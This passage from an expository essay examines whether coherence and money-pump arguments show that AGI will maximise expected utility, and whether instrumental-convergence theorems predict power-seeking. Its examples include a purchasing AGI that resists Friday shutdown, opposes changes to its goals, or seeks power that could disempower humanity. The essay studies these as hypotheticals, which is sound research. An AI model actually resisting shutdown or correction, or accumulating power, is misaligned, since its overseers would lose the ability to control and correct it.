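A failure of completeness would matter more, and philosophers disagree about whether a money pump exists for agents that violate it. An agent violates completeness if it has a "preferential gap" between two options, so that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by asking whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

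Doubts about the completeness axiom predate the debate about AI. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The paper drops the axiom and represents an agent's preferences by a family of utility functions. In such models, the agent prefers one option to another only when the functions agree. A purchasing AGI with one function for cost and another for pollution would have no preference between a cheap, dirty supplier and an expensive, clean one.

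Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility (EU) to avoid sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, establish only what follows from their axioms. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that any policy that does not maximise EU is worse than some other policy in at least one circumstance and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive EU maximisation from the absence of vulnerabilities, overlooking the need to assume completeness and continuity.

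In a comment on Thornley's post, a critic gave a short theorem. If an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, and nobody can profit by trading it through a cycle of swaps, then its preferences contain no cycles like the one in the timber example. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent without cycles need not maximise EU. The critic acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every swap assumes that its preferences are complete. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

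An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losing money in the simplest money pump. Someone with the egg might swap it for the album, and later swap the album and a dollar for the egg, since they have no preference between the options at each step. They would then be back where they started, but a dollar poorer. However, they could equally well refuse either swap.

Gustafsson's stronger version consists of four offers that the agent knows in advance, and again accepting one ends the trading:

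1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer the agent might accept or refuse, so it could end up with the album less a dollar. To be safe, it would take the album at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. So if it refuses the first offer, it may end up with the egg less $2, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the egg less $1. It therefore pays the dollar at the first offer as a precaution, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

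Thornley thinks an agent can avoid exploitation by following a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. If it has refused to keep the egg for $1, it will not keep it for $2, and if it has refused the album, it will not take the album less a dollar. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer and end up with either the egg or the album. Thornley shows that following this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences.

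Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether the options an agent has given up should affect its later choices. Gustafsson assumes that these are sunk costs and that only the options still ahead should guide a choice. Thornley's policy violates this assumption. Gustafsson may be right that a perfectly rational agent would ignore its history, but a forecaster wants to know what an AGI will do. A system can easily keep a list of the offers it has refused, and if the list protects it from losses, training that punishes losses would not discourage it from keeping the list. Thornley therefore seems to have the better argument for predicting AGI behaviour.

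To predict what an agent following the policy will choose, one has to know what it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent refuses to swap the album for the egg less a dollar, just as if it now preferred the album. But an agent that started with the album and had never turned down the egg might accept the same swap. No single ranking of the egg and the album fits both agents, which answers the objection that an agent following the policy has simply completed its preferences.

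If completeness fails, so do other parts of the argument. For example, someone might be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefer three to one. Their preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle, and Gustafsson's money pump against them assumes completeness. His argument for continuity and his money pump for the full version of independence also assume it. The money pumps against the timber cycle and the reversal between Leeds and Hull do not depend on completeness.

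In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. Wentworth had earlier seen nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever of anchovy and mushroom pizza it already has. But an agent that sticks with what it has can miss out on a gain. Suppose it has an album, and has no preference between the album and an egg. It could swap the album for the egg, and then the egg for the album plus a dollar. If it refuses every trade that it does not strictly prefer, it never makes the first swap and so never gets the dollar. An agent that plans both swaps together would get the dollar, so the loss comes from how the agent chooses and not from the gap in its preferences.

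*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. Petersen's agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable, excluding any that it earlier ranked strictly below another of those plans. The theorems show that this agent is never forced into a sure loss and never drifts into one, even under uncertainty. Petersen also finds that, if no new options appear, the agent does not gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. If options appear that it had not thought of, its preferences may become partly complete, but some gaps always remain.

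A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent merely completes its preferences all at once, at the first step, when it picks a plan. In Petersen's example, a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards one of them at random. We can predict where it will stop only once it is walking, when it acts as if it had preferred that option all along. So the commenter has a point about predictions made midway through a plan, but a forecaster making a prediction before the AGI has chosen a plan cannot assume a single utility function.

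The economist Peter Hammond derived EU without money pumps in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), using decision trees that branch at choices and at chance events. He assumes that an agent's behaviour depends only on the possible consequences, whatever the shape of the tree, and that it chooses in the later part of a tree just as it would if that part were the whole tree. These assumptions imply complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence, but he has to assume continuity separately. An agent that follows Thornley's policy breaks the second assumption, because its choice in the later part of a tree depends on what it refused earlier. The dispute is therefore much the same as with Gustafsson.

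Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he wants to model an AGI's behaviour, whereas he takes Thornley to ask whether it will actually decide by maximising EU. He does not argue the point in detail, and this difference may not be enough for the money pump to succeed. A preferential gap affects behaviour. For example, an agent may trade the egg for the album but refuse to trade the album back for the egg plus a dollar. An EU model that assigns one number to each item cannot reproduce both choices.

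Current training methods may favour complete preferences for a reason unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that when developers collect human judgements to align AI systems, they generally make people say which of two answers is better and do not let them call the answers incomparable. The paper argues that this is a flaw and that AI assistants should work with several utilities at once. If developers turn such judgements into a single score for every answer, they reward the system according to a complete ranking. Whether the system then has complete preferences about suppliers, or about its own shutdown, depends on what it learns from those rewards. Developers who followed the paper's advice would deliberately build AGI with incomplete preferences.

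### The case that AGI will avoid exploitation

Even if a money pump could exploit any agent that violates an axiom, proponents would still have to show that AGI will not be exploitable. Omohundro's early argument was that an AI is made of code, so it can rewrite itself to remove its vulnerabilities. Bales is unsure that AGIs would do this and instead considers what he calls optimisation power, the work and resources that go into making a system capable.

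Developers will try hard to make their systems competent, and companies will keep and fund the systems that perform well and abandon the others. AI will probably help too, for example by generating training data or discovering better training algorithms. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should make AGI less exploitable than it would otherwise be. Bales accepts this but does not think it shows that AGI will avoid exploitation altogether.

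He begins with organisations that have survived fierce competition although their preferences can form cycles. Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Z | X | Y |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board can have intransitive preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive. For example, Alice and Bob might outvote Carol for X over Y, Alice and Carol might outvote Bob for Y over Z, and Bob and Carol might outvote Alice for Z over X. Democracies can also cycle as one government replaces another. Companies and countries still make decisions by voting, presumably because the cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other advantages.

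The board can be exploited in practice, though usually by someone inside it. A chair who wants X can first hold the vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then put Y against X. A chair who wants Z can start with X against Y. People know about this problem and still use majority voting, which supports Bales's view that an organisation can tolerate some exploitability. But a board must combine the wishes of several people, and an AGI with one set of preferences need not, so the comparison is limited.

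More intelligent agents might even be easier to exploit. Bales cites work suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and can have preferences about all of them, so it has more opportunities to be inconsistent. Bales does not consider this decisive. The "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, can be tested by measurement.

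### What protection from money pumps is worth

Bales then argues that an AGI would gain less from being unexploitable than it seems. A money pump does no harm if nobody operates it, and to operate it someone would need to know the AGI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the preferences are cyclic only with respect to some rare mineral, for example, the exploiter would need access to it. Losses can also occur without an exploiter, if the AGI happens to face the wrong choices in the wrong order because of prices and deliveries, but this gives it a reason to avoid only the cycles it is likely to run into.

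He also points out that satisfying the axioms protects an agent from only one narrow form of exploitation. Exploiters can still use false information, economic power or violence. For example, a supplier could send the purchasing AGI forged safety certificates, and the AGI would lose money however consistent its preferences were.

Money pumps may be more of a threat to AGI than to people. Bales notes that an adversary might obtain an AGI's source code. The same system might also run in thousands of firms, so a supplier who found a cycle at one firm could exploit it at all of them. Trades would be fast and cheap, and the supplier could use an AI to search for cycles. These differences make consistency more valuable, especially in ordinary commercial dealings, but they don't make every inconsistency worth removing.

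Making an AGI consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on something else, and the benefits of the two can differ greatly. Suppose a supplier leads the purchasing AGI round the timber cycle a thousand times, and the firm loses a penny on each of the three trades in a cycle. Its total loss is £30. If better forecasts of timber prices would cut 1% from a materials bill of £1 million, they would save £10,000, so the developers would do better to work on those. At £50 a trade, the same thousand rounds would cost the firm £150,000, and fixing the cycle would become urgent.

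Maximising expected utility can also require too much computation. An AGI that keeps track of 300 yes-or-no facts about its suppliers faces 2^300, or about 10^90, possible states of the world, too many to weigh one at a time. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, computing the act with the highest expected utility is in general intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. Some researchers argue that this applies to the as-if reading too, because an agent that always chose as if it maximised expected utility would have solved the intractable problem somehow, whatever it computes inside.

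This is a strong objection to the claim that AGI will maximise EU exactly and in every situation, but a weaker one to the claim that it will do so approximately. The AGI could group its 300 facts into 20 broader ones, which leaves about a million states but ignores some detail. It could also use shortcuts that usually lead to a good choice. An EU model would then predict its behaviour fairly well, except where the ignored details matter.

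The last disadvantage Bales describes arises if an AGI trains its own successor. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, even though the AGI prefers C. The AGI therefore has a reason not to give its successor transitive preferences. This is probably the least important of the disadvantages, because it applies only to an AGI that already has cyclic preferences, cares about the outcomes of everyone's dealings, not just its own, and controls its successor's training.

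Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He gives no figures, and nobody could yet provide them for AGI. But the premise he opposes is so extreme that a single harmless cycle would make it false. Showing that developers will leave some cycles in place is much easier than showing that those cycles will matter.

### How much coherence to expect

Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, have both defended claims that do not require an agent to be perfectly coherent, meaning that all its choices fit one set of preferences that satisfies the axioms. In 2015 Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Bales discusses a version of this claim in which an AGI avoids the kinds of exploitation that humans can carry out, and so behaves like an EU maximiser in most of its dealings with them. Grace argued in 2021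 that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force can exist even if it never produces a perfectly coherent agent.

Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for losses that people notice. If the purchasing AGI kept paying to swap oak for ash, ash for beech and beech for oak, the firm would complain and the developers would retrain it. But people can't correct inconsistencies they haven't noticed, and a more capable AI might find some of these. An AGI could therefore appear coherent to its owners and still lose money to another AGI.

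The force Grace describes exists wherever incoherence leaves an agent worse off and training or selection responds to that loss. In stating the coherence argument, she allows that the situations in which an agent would lose out may never arise. If they don't, training has no loss to respond to. The force also differs between the axioms. It is strongest against cyclic preferences, which can lose an agent money on every round. It is weaker against preferential gaps, because an agent can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down. Money pumps provide no force towards continuity.

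Even a strong force towards coherence does not determine which preferences an AGI ends up with. Developers could repair the timber cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each repair would produce a ranking with a different favourite timber. The furniture maker could therefore be certain that training had removed the cycle and still not know whether to expect oak, ash or beech.

Bales still thinks that considerations of exploitation will tend to push AGI towards approximate EU maximisation, mostly in situations it meets often and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. With current methods, he would expect the approximation to be best in situations that resemble training. For the purchasing AGI, these are routine orders from regular suppliers, where the firm can reasonably expect it to choose between the same offers in the same way each week. If the AGI had to decide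 for the first time whether to buy a sawmill, the argument would give the firm much less reason to expect a choice that fits the same utility function.

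## What expected utility predicts when the goals are unknown

Suppose the furniture maker knew that its purchasing AGI acted as if it maximised expected utility (EU). Bales rejects the third premise, that knowing this would help people predict the AGI's behaviour. His reason is that every possible course of behaviour maximises EU for some utility function.

### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

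His example is a cycle like the timber one, in which an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. A modeller can remove the cycle by treating an apple now and an apple later as different outcomes. These invented utilities fit all three swaps:

| | Utility of keeping the old fruit | Utility of getting the new fruit |
|---|---|---|
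| Time 1 | Apple: 1 | Banana: 3 |
| Time 2 | Banana: 1 | Carrot: 3 |
| Time 3 | Carrot: 1 | Apple: 3 |

The agent gains two units of utility from each swap, so it should pay the penny if it values the penny at less than two units. A modeller can explain any behaviour as utility maximisation in the same way, by assigning positive utility to each thing the agent did and zero to everything it could have done instead.

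A money pump therefore reveals a mistake only if we have already decided which outcomes count as the same. When the purchasing AGI paid to go from oak to ash to beech and back to oak, it seemed to lose money for nothing because we assumed it had no special wish for oak on a Wednesday.

Credences give the modeller just as much freedom. Suppose we assume that the AGI wants only the lowest cost, and it buys from the most expensive supplier. It could still be maximising expected utility if it believes all the other suppliers are about to go bankrupt. So we also have to constrain its credences, for example by arguing that an AGI's beliefs will roughly follow the evidence.

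Bales suggests two ways to find out what an AGI's utility function might look like. If developers build AGI with techniques recognisably descended from current ones, research on those techniques may reveal what sort of goals to expect. There may also be general reasons to expect simple utility functions, either because they take less computation or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. For example, an AGI that wants cheap timber is more plausible than one with a different favourite timber for each day of the year.

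Assuming that an AGI's goals are simple still leaves much of its behaviour unpredictable. "Lowest recorded cost" and "lowest true cost" are about equally simple goals, but only an AGI with the first has a reason to alter the records. The EU argument was also attractive because it seemed to yield predictions from very few assumptions about AGI, and both of Bales's suggestions give up that advantage.

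### Goals that serve most other goals

Some researchers think a forecaster can predict some of an AGI's actions without knowing its goals, because certain actions serve most goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses behind this approach. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

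Bostrom's candidates for instrumental goals are surviving, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as forms of power. An AGI that wants cheap timber and one that wants beautiful timber will order different timber, but both need money and need to keep running.

Bales thinks this could make an EU model informative if AGIs have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. For example, a system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, can always use more computers and more years, while a system whose goal is to win one game this afternoon has much less use for them.

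### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the chances of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

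A small example with invented numbers shows how the result works. Suppose an agent cares only about the state it ends up in. If it keeps running, it can end up in any of four states. If it lets people switch it off, it ends up in a fifth state and can never leave. Knowing nothing about its goals, we might treat all 120 possible rankings of the five states as equally likely. Each state comes first in 24 rankings, so staying on is best in 96 of the 120, or 4 out of 5.

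Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by permuting rewards, which means assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other four states makes that state best instead. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and swapping with each of the remaining three states gives further functions that favour staying on. "Most" reward functions favour staying on in the sense that, whichever function we start from, at least as many of its permutations favour staying on as favour shutdown.

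The paper applies the result to the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player will die at once by going left but can reach thousands of different long-run situations by going elsewhere. If the agent cares about its average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it best not to go left, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

The paper defines the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

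POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer influence it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

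If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two other states to settle in, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three to choose from, the power is 3/4.

The action that gives an agent more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a state with access to three final states, and the other to a state with access to only two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). But this path is a detour unless the agent prefers the third final state, so it is the best choice for only a third of goals.

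Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

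Later work removed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many "retargetable" decision procedures, meaning roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting such as the goal. This covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes, even if it often fails to choose the best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) infers that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. The objection that real systems are not optimal is therefore weaker against this later work than against the original theorem.

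### Dreamland

The 4 out of 5 figure depends on how many states lie on each side of the choice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much this matters with a case he calls Dreamland. In this case, developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave.

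Suppose developers replace shutdown in the example above with 20 such states and keep the other four. If each of the 24 states is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, entering Dreamland is best in 20 cases out of 24. Avoiding shutdown was best in 80% of cases, but staying out of Dreamland is best in only 17%, even though the agent is no more useful there than it was when switched off.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

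A defender could say that goals usually concern the world outside the machine. An AGI that wants cheap timber does not care which sheep it counts, so the 20 states should count as one, and staying out is again best in 4 cases out of 5. This is reasonable, but it assumes something about what the AGI wants, and the same kind of assumption can be made about the four running states. If the AGI doesn't care how they differ, they should count as one too, and the chance that staying out is best falls to one half.

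So a forecaster has to count the differences an agent cares about, which is impossible without knowing something about its goals. The same problem arose with the apple and the banana, where the prediction depended on which outcomes we treated as the same.

A better reply compares the agent's options instead of counting. An agent outside Dreamland can usually count sheep too, so staying out keeps every option it would have inside and adds others. Whatever its goal, the agent has no reason to enter unless it values being in Dreamland for its own sake or has to give something up to stay out.

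### Power as a wider range of options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) develops this idea of keeping every option and adding more. Its agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three final outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises EU, though he doubts the argument that AGIs must do so to avoid sure losses. In his sense, the agent has more power when it can still bring about a wider range of prospects (probability distributions over outcomes).

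To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he imagines that its utility function is random. Three conditions apply:

1. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a particular utility.
2. No utility function is impossible in advance.
3. The agent almost certainly cares about something, so it does not give every outcome the same utility.

Suppose such a random agent chooses between two positions, one of which has more of some feature, such as power. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. The feature is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of generating the utilities that satisfies the three conditions.

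He then compares four definitions of power. In the table, the purchasing AGI chooses between contracts A and B, and the examples are about which town's supplier will provide the varnish.

| Definition | When B gives more power than A | Example | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B offers every prospect that A offers, and more | A: Leeds or Hull. B: Leeds, Hull or York | Strict |
| Interiority | B extends A's prospects in every direction | A: the AGI names one of three suppliers, who gets the order with probability 0.6, while the others have 0.2 each. B: the same with 0.8 and 0.1 | Absolute |
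| Permuted inclusion | B would include A's prospects, and more, if some outcomes changed places | A: Leeds ½, Hull ⅓, York ⅙. B: Leeds ⅓, Hull ½, York ⅙, or Leeds ⅙, Hull ⅔, York ⅙ | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B would extend A's prospects in every direction if some outcomes changed places | A: a coin toss between York and Bath. B: Leeds or Hull, as the AGI prefers | Strict |

With inclusion, the AGI can never do worse under contract B. It does strictly better if York is its favourite, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise the contracts are equally good and it picks one at random, so it chooses B with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

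Interiority gives a stronger result because B makes whichever supplier the AGI prefers more likely to get the order. The AGI therefore chooses B unless it is indifferent between all three suppliers.

Surprisingly, under permuted inclusion a random agent is no more likely to take B than A, even though only B offers a choice. An AGI does best with A if it prefers Leeds to Hull and with B if it prefers Hull to Leeds, so each contract has an even chance of being chosen. B's extra option is useful only to an AGI that would have chosen B without it.

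Under permuted interiority, an AGI that prefers both York and Bath to Leeds and Hull will still take the coin toss, so not every AGI converges on B. Tarsney does not calculate how much more likely B is, because that requires a specific assumption about the distribution of the random utilities. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the AGI chooses B with probability 17/24, or about 71%.

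These results support several items on Bostrom's list. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so survival offers more options by inclusion. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for resources is weaker, because money or computing power would have to help with every possible goal. An agent may also be willing to give something up or take risks to reach a position with more power by inclusion. If the position has more power by interiority, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others will certainly accept some small risk to reach it.

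Tarsney defines power without reference to what the agent wants, so the conclusion that power is useful is not true by definition, as it would be if power just meant being able to do more of what one wants. He accepts that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary. A more serious limitation is that real choices usually involve trade-offs. To get access to York, for example, the purchasing AGI may have to give up a discount from Leeds, and then neither contract includes the other.

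### Choices that power does not rank

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still be a convergent goal. Suppose four suppliers are bidding for a contract, and the purchasing AGI can have either a veto or a boost. A veto lets it exclude one supplier, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance of winning. A boost lets it raise one supplier's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

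An AGI that is easy to please might assign a utility of 0 to one supplier and 1 to the other three. It then prefers the veto, which is worth 1, to the boost, which is worth 5/6. An AGI that is hard to please might assign 1 to one supplier and 0 to the others. It then prefers the boost, which is worth 1/2, to the veto, which is worth 1/3. Which one a random agent is more likely to choose depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and none of Tarsney's three conditions determines which is the case.

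This substantially limits what a forecaster can predict without knowing an AGI's goals. The forecaster may be sure that the AGI will want more power and still not know which of two options it will think gives it more. To find out, the forecaster needs to know something about how the AGI came to have its goals.

The limit matters less when one of the options is close to absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty). Whatever an agent wants, no other position has a higher expected utility. Nobody is likely to achieve this fully, but Tarsney shows that being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive. If AGIs have a good chance of getting that much power, a forecaster who doesn't know whether they are easy or hard to please can still predict that most of them will be tempted by it.

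However, an AGI that is tempted to gain absolute power won't necessarily try. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.4 if it carries on as normal, 1 if it gains absolute power and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 40%. If it instead expected 0.95 from carrying on as normal, its chance of success would have to be above 95%.

Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. In such a world, pursuing power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life, and we may learn fairly little from instrumental convergence. So the usefulness of the thesis depends partly on how much power an AGI could realistically obtain, which depends on its abilities and surroundings as well as its goals.

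### From useful goals to pursued goals

Critics of instrumental convergence argue that it is much easier to show that power would be useful to an AGI than to show that the AGI will pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. So a forecaster also has to consider what an AGI would give up or put at risk by pursuing power.

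Some people reply that acquiring resources could have far smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes that we know something about the agent's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because some downsides, such as lost time or the risk of failure, may matter to many different agents, and greater ability would reduce them. But he is right that others can depend on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to fetch a pint of milk as soon as possible has a reason not to stop and gather resources on the way, however good it is at gathering them.

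Gallow also assumes that the agent's desires are random, and then asks which acts it is likely to choose in a given decision. If n acts are available, he counts an act as convergent in a minimal sense when the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. He finds that the agent is biased in this sense towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or resources.

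Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, helps explain the bias against chance with a case in which the agent can either bring about any outcome for certain or choose an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. In the purchasing example, the AGI can order from Leeds, Hull or York, or let a broker pick one at random. The expected utility of using the broker is an average of the expected utilities of the three direct orders, so it can't be higher than the best of them. But if the AGI also cares about how it chooses, and enjoys surprises, using the broker could be best, so the prediction again depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

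The bias towards keeping one's desires also has critics. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal is not a mistake about how to achieve one's goals. By the time the change sets back the old goal, the agent no longer has that goal. This may be right about rationality, but a forecaster needs to know what the agent will do before its goal changes. If the purchasing AGI judges a proposed change by its present goal of low costs, and the change would make it spend more, it will tend to oppose the change whether or not rationality requires it to.

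Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney shows that an agent tends to prefer the more powerful of two positions when his definitions of power rank them. Gallow considers decisions in which the acts also differ in many other ways, and those definitions often don't rank the options. Both find some truth in instrumental convergence, but Gallow thinks it gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

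Thorstad, who also thinks the usual arguments prove too little, divides the route from useful to dangerous into three claims of increasing strength:

1. *Goal realisation.* Some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

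An agent with several goals may refuse to gain power at the expense of its other goals. A person can accept that money would help him with many of his aims and still refuse to rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent's interest in resources may also be limited. Someone who wants a monthly salary has some interest in money but need not have any in ruling the world.

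Thorstad thinks the theorems about staying switched on don't close these gaps. A system might resist shutdown to save whales. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use it entirely for people's benefit. We can't tell whether achieving an AGI's goals would harm anyone until we know something about those goals.

Defenders can partly explain why pursuing power could lead to catastrophe by appealing to broadly scoped goals. A system whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible has no natural point at which to stop acquiring computers, and humans use energy and land that it could use. Tarsney describes three ways an AGI's pursuit of power could then be catastrophic: people might lose control of their future, the AGI might use its power to achieve a harmful final goal, or it might harm people while gaining power.

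But he doesn't assume that one agent's gain is always another's loss. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power is worth fighting over when agents want different things and none will give way, so an argument for catastrophe also needs a reason to expect such conflict. Conflict is easy to foresee if an AGI wants an unlimited number of computers, but much less so if it wants a year's supply of varnish.

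### Whether an AGI's goals would be random

Turner and colleagues' theorem and Tarsney's results both describe agents whose goals we know almost nothing about. Thorstad objects that these results may tell us very little about a trained agent. An AGI acts on its own values, even if most permutations of those values would favour something else.

He illustrates this with his own values. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of arranging the four numbers, one of the crimes gets the highest value. If we treated every arrangement as equally likely, we would give him a 75% chance of preferring a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would raise that figure. But most of those arrangements were never likely, because people don't acquire their values at random.

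The theorems would be more relevant if an AGI could easily have ended up with permuted values, for instance after slightly different training. Thorstad argues that this is unlikely to be true of a highly intelligent system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, accepting that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage a harmful pursuit of power.

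The purchasing AGI shows why this could be hard even if nobody shuffles anything. The furniture maker wants low costs and successfully gives the AGI that goal. The firm also wants to switch the AGI off on Fridays, but doesn't include this in the goal. If the AGI finds the best bargains on Fridays, its goal gives it a reason to stay on. This incentive to avoid shutdown comes from an ordinary, intended goal, whereas Thorstad's example suggests that it would take a strange and unlikely one.

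Thorstad can reply that a well-trained AGI would also have other values, including some respect for the firm's decisions, just as he has reasons not to rob banks. The theorems don't settle whether it would have these values or whether they would be strong enough, because that depends on how training shapes its goals.

Tarsney defends a more modest use of them. If most kinds of goals favour seeking power, and if it is hard to align an AI system's values with ours and to check that we have succeeded, then before releasing an AGI we shouldn't be extremely confident that we have removed the tendency. He notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. But he is unsure whether alignment will be that hard, and he leaves open that AGIs might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

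He also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself, even when it would help them. If the dislike can be strong enough, we can no longer be certain that an agent will take the more powerful option. But if we know nothing about its values, it is just as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. These possibilities may cancel out, leaving an overall tendency to choose power. This argument should not much reassure or alarm a developer who has deliberately trained an AGI to avoid power, because that developer knows something about its values.

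### What a forecaster has to add

Thorstad draws two lessons about method. The first is that researchers should state what they mean by power, because the word can mean either keeping options open or disempowering humanity. The second, which Gallow shares, is that they should stop expecting to predict an AGI's motives from almost no assumptions about it. Thorstad thinks an argument that AGI will seek power needs explicit premises about how the system works, how well it learns values and what environment it was trained in. Gallow asks for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

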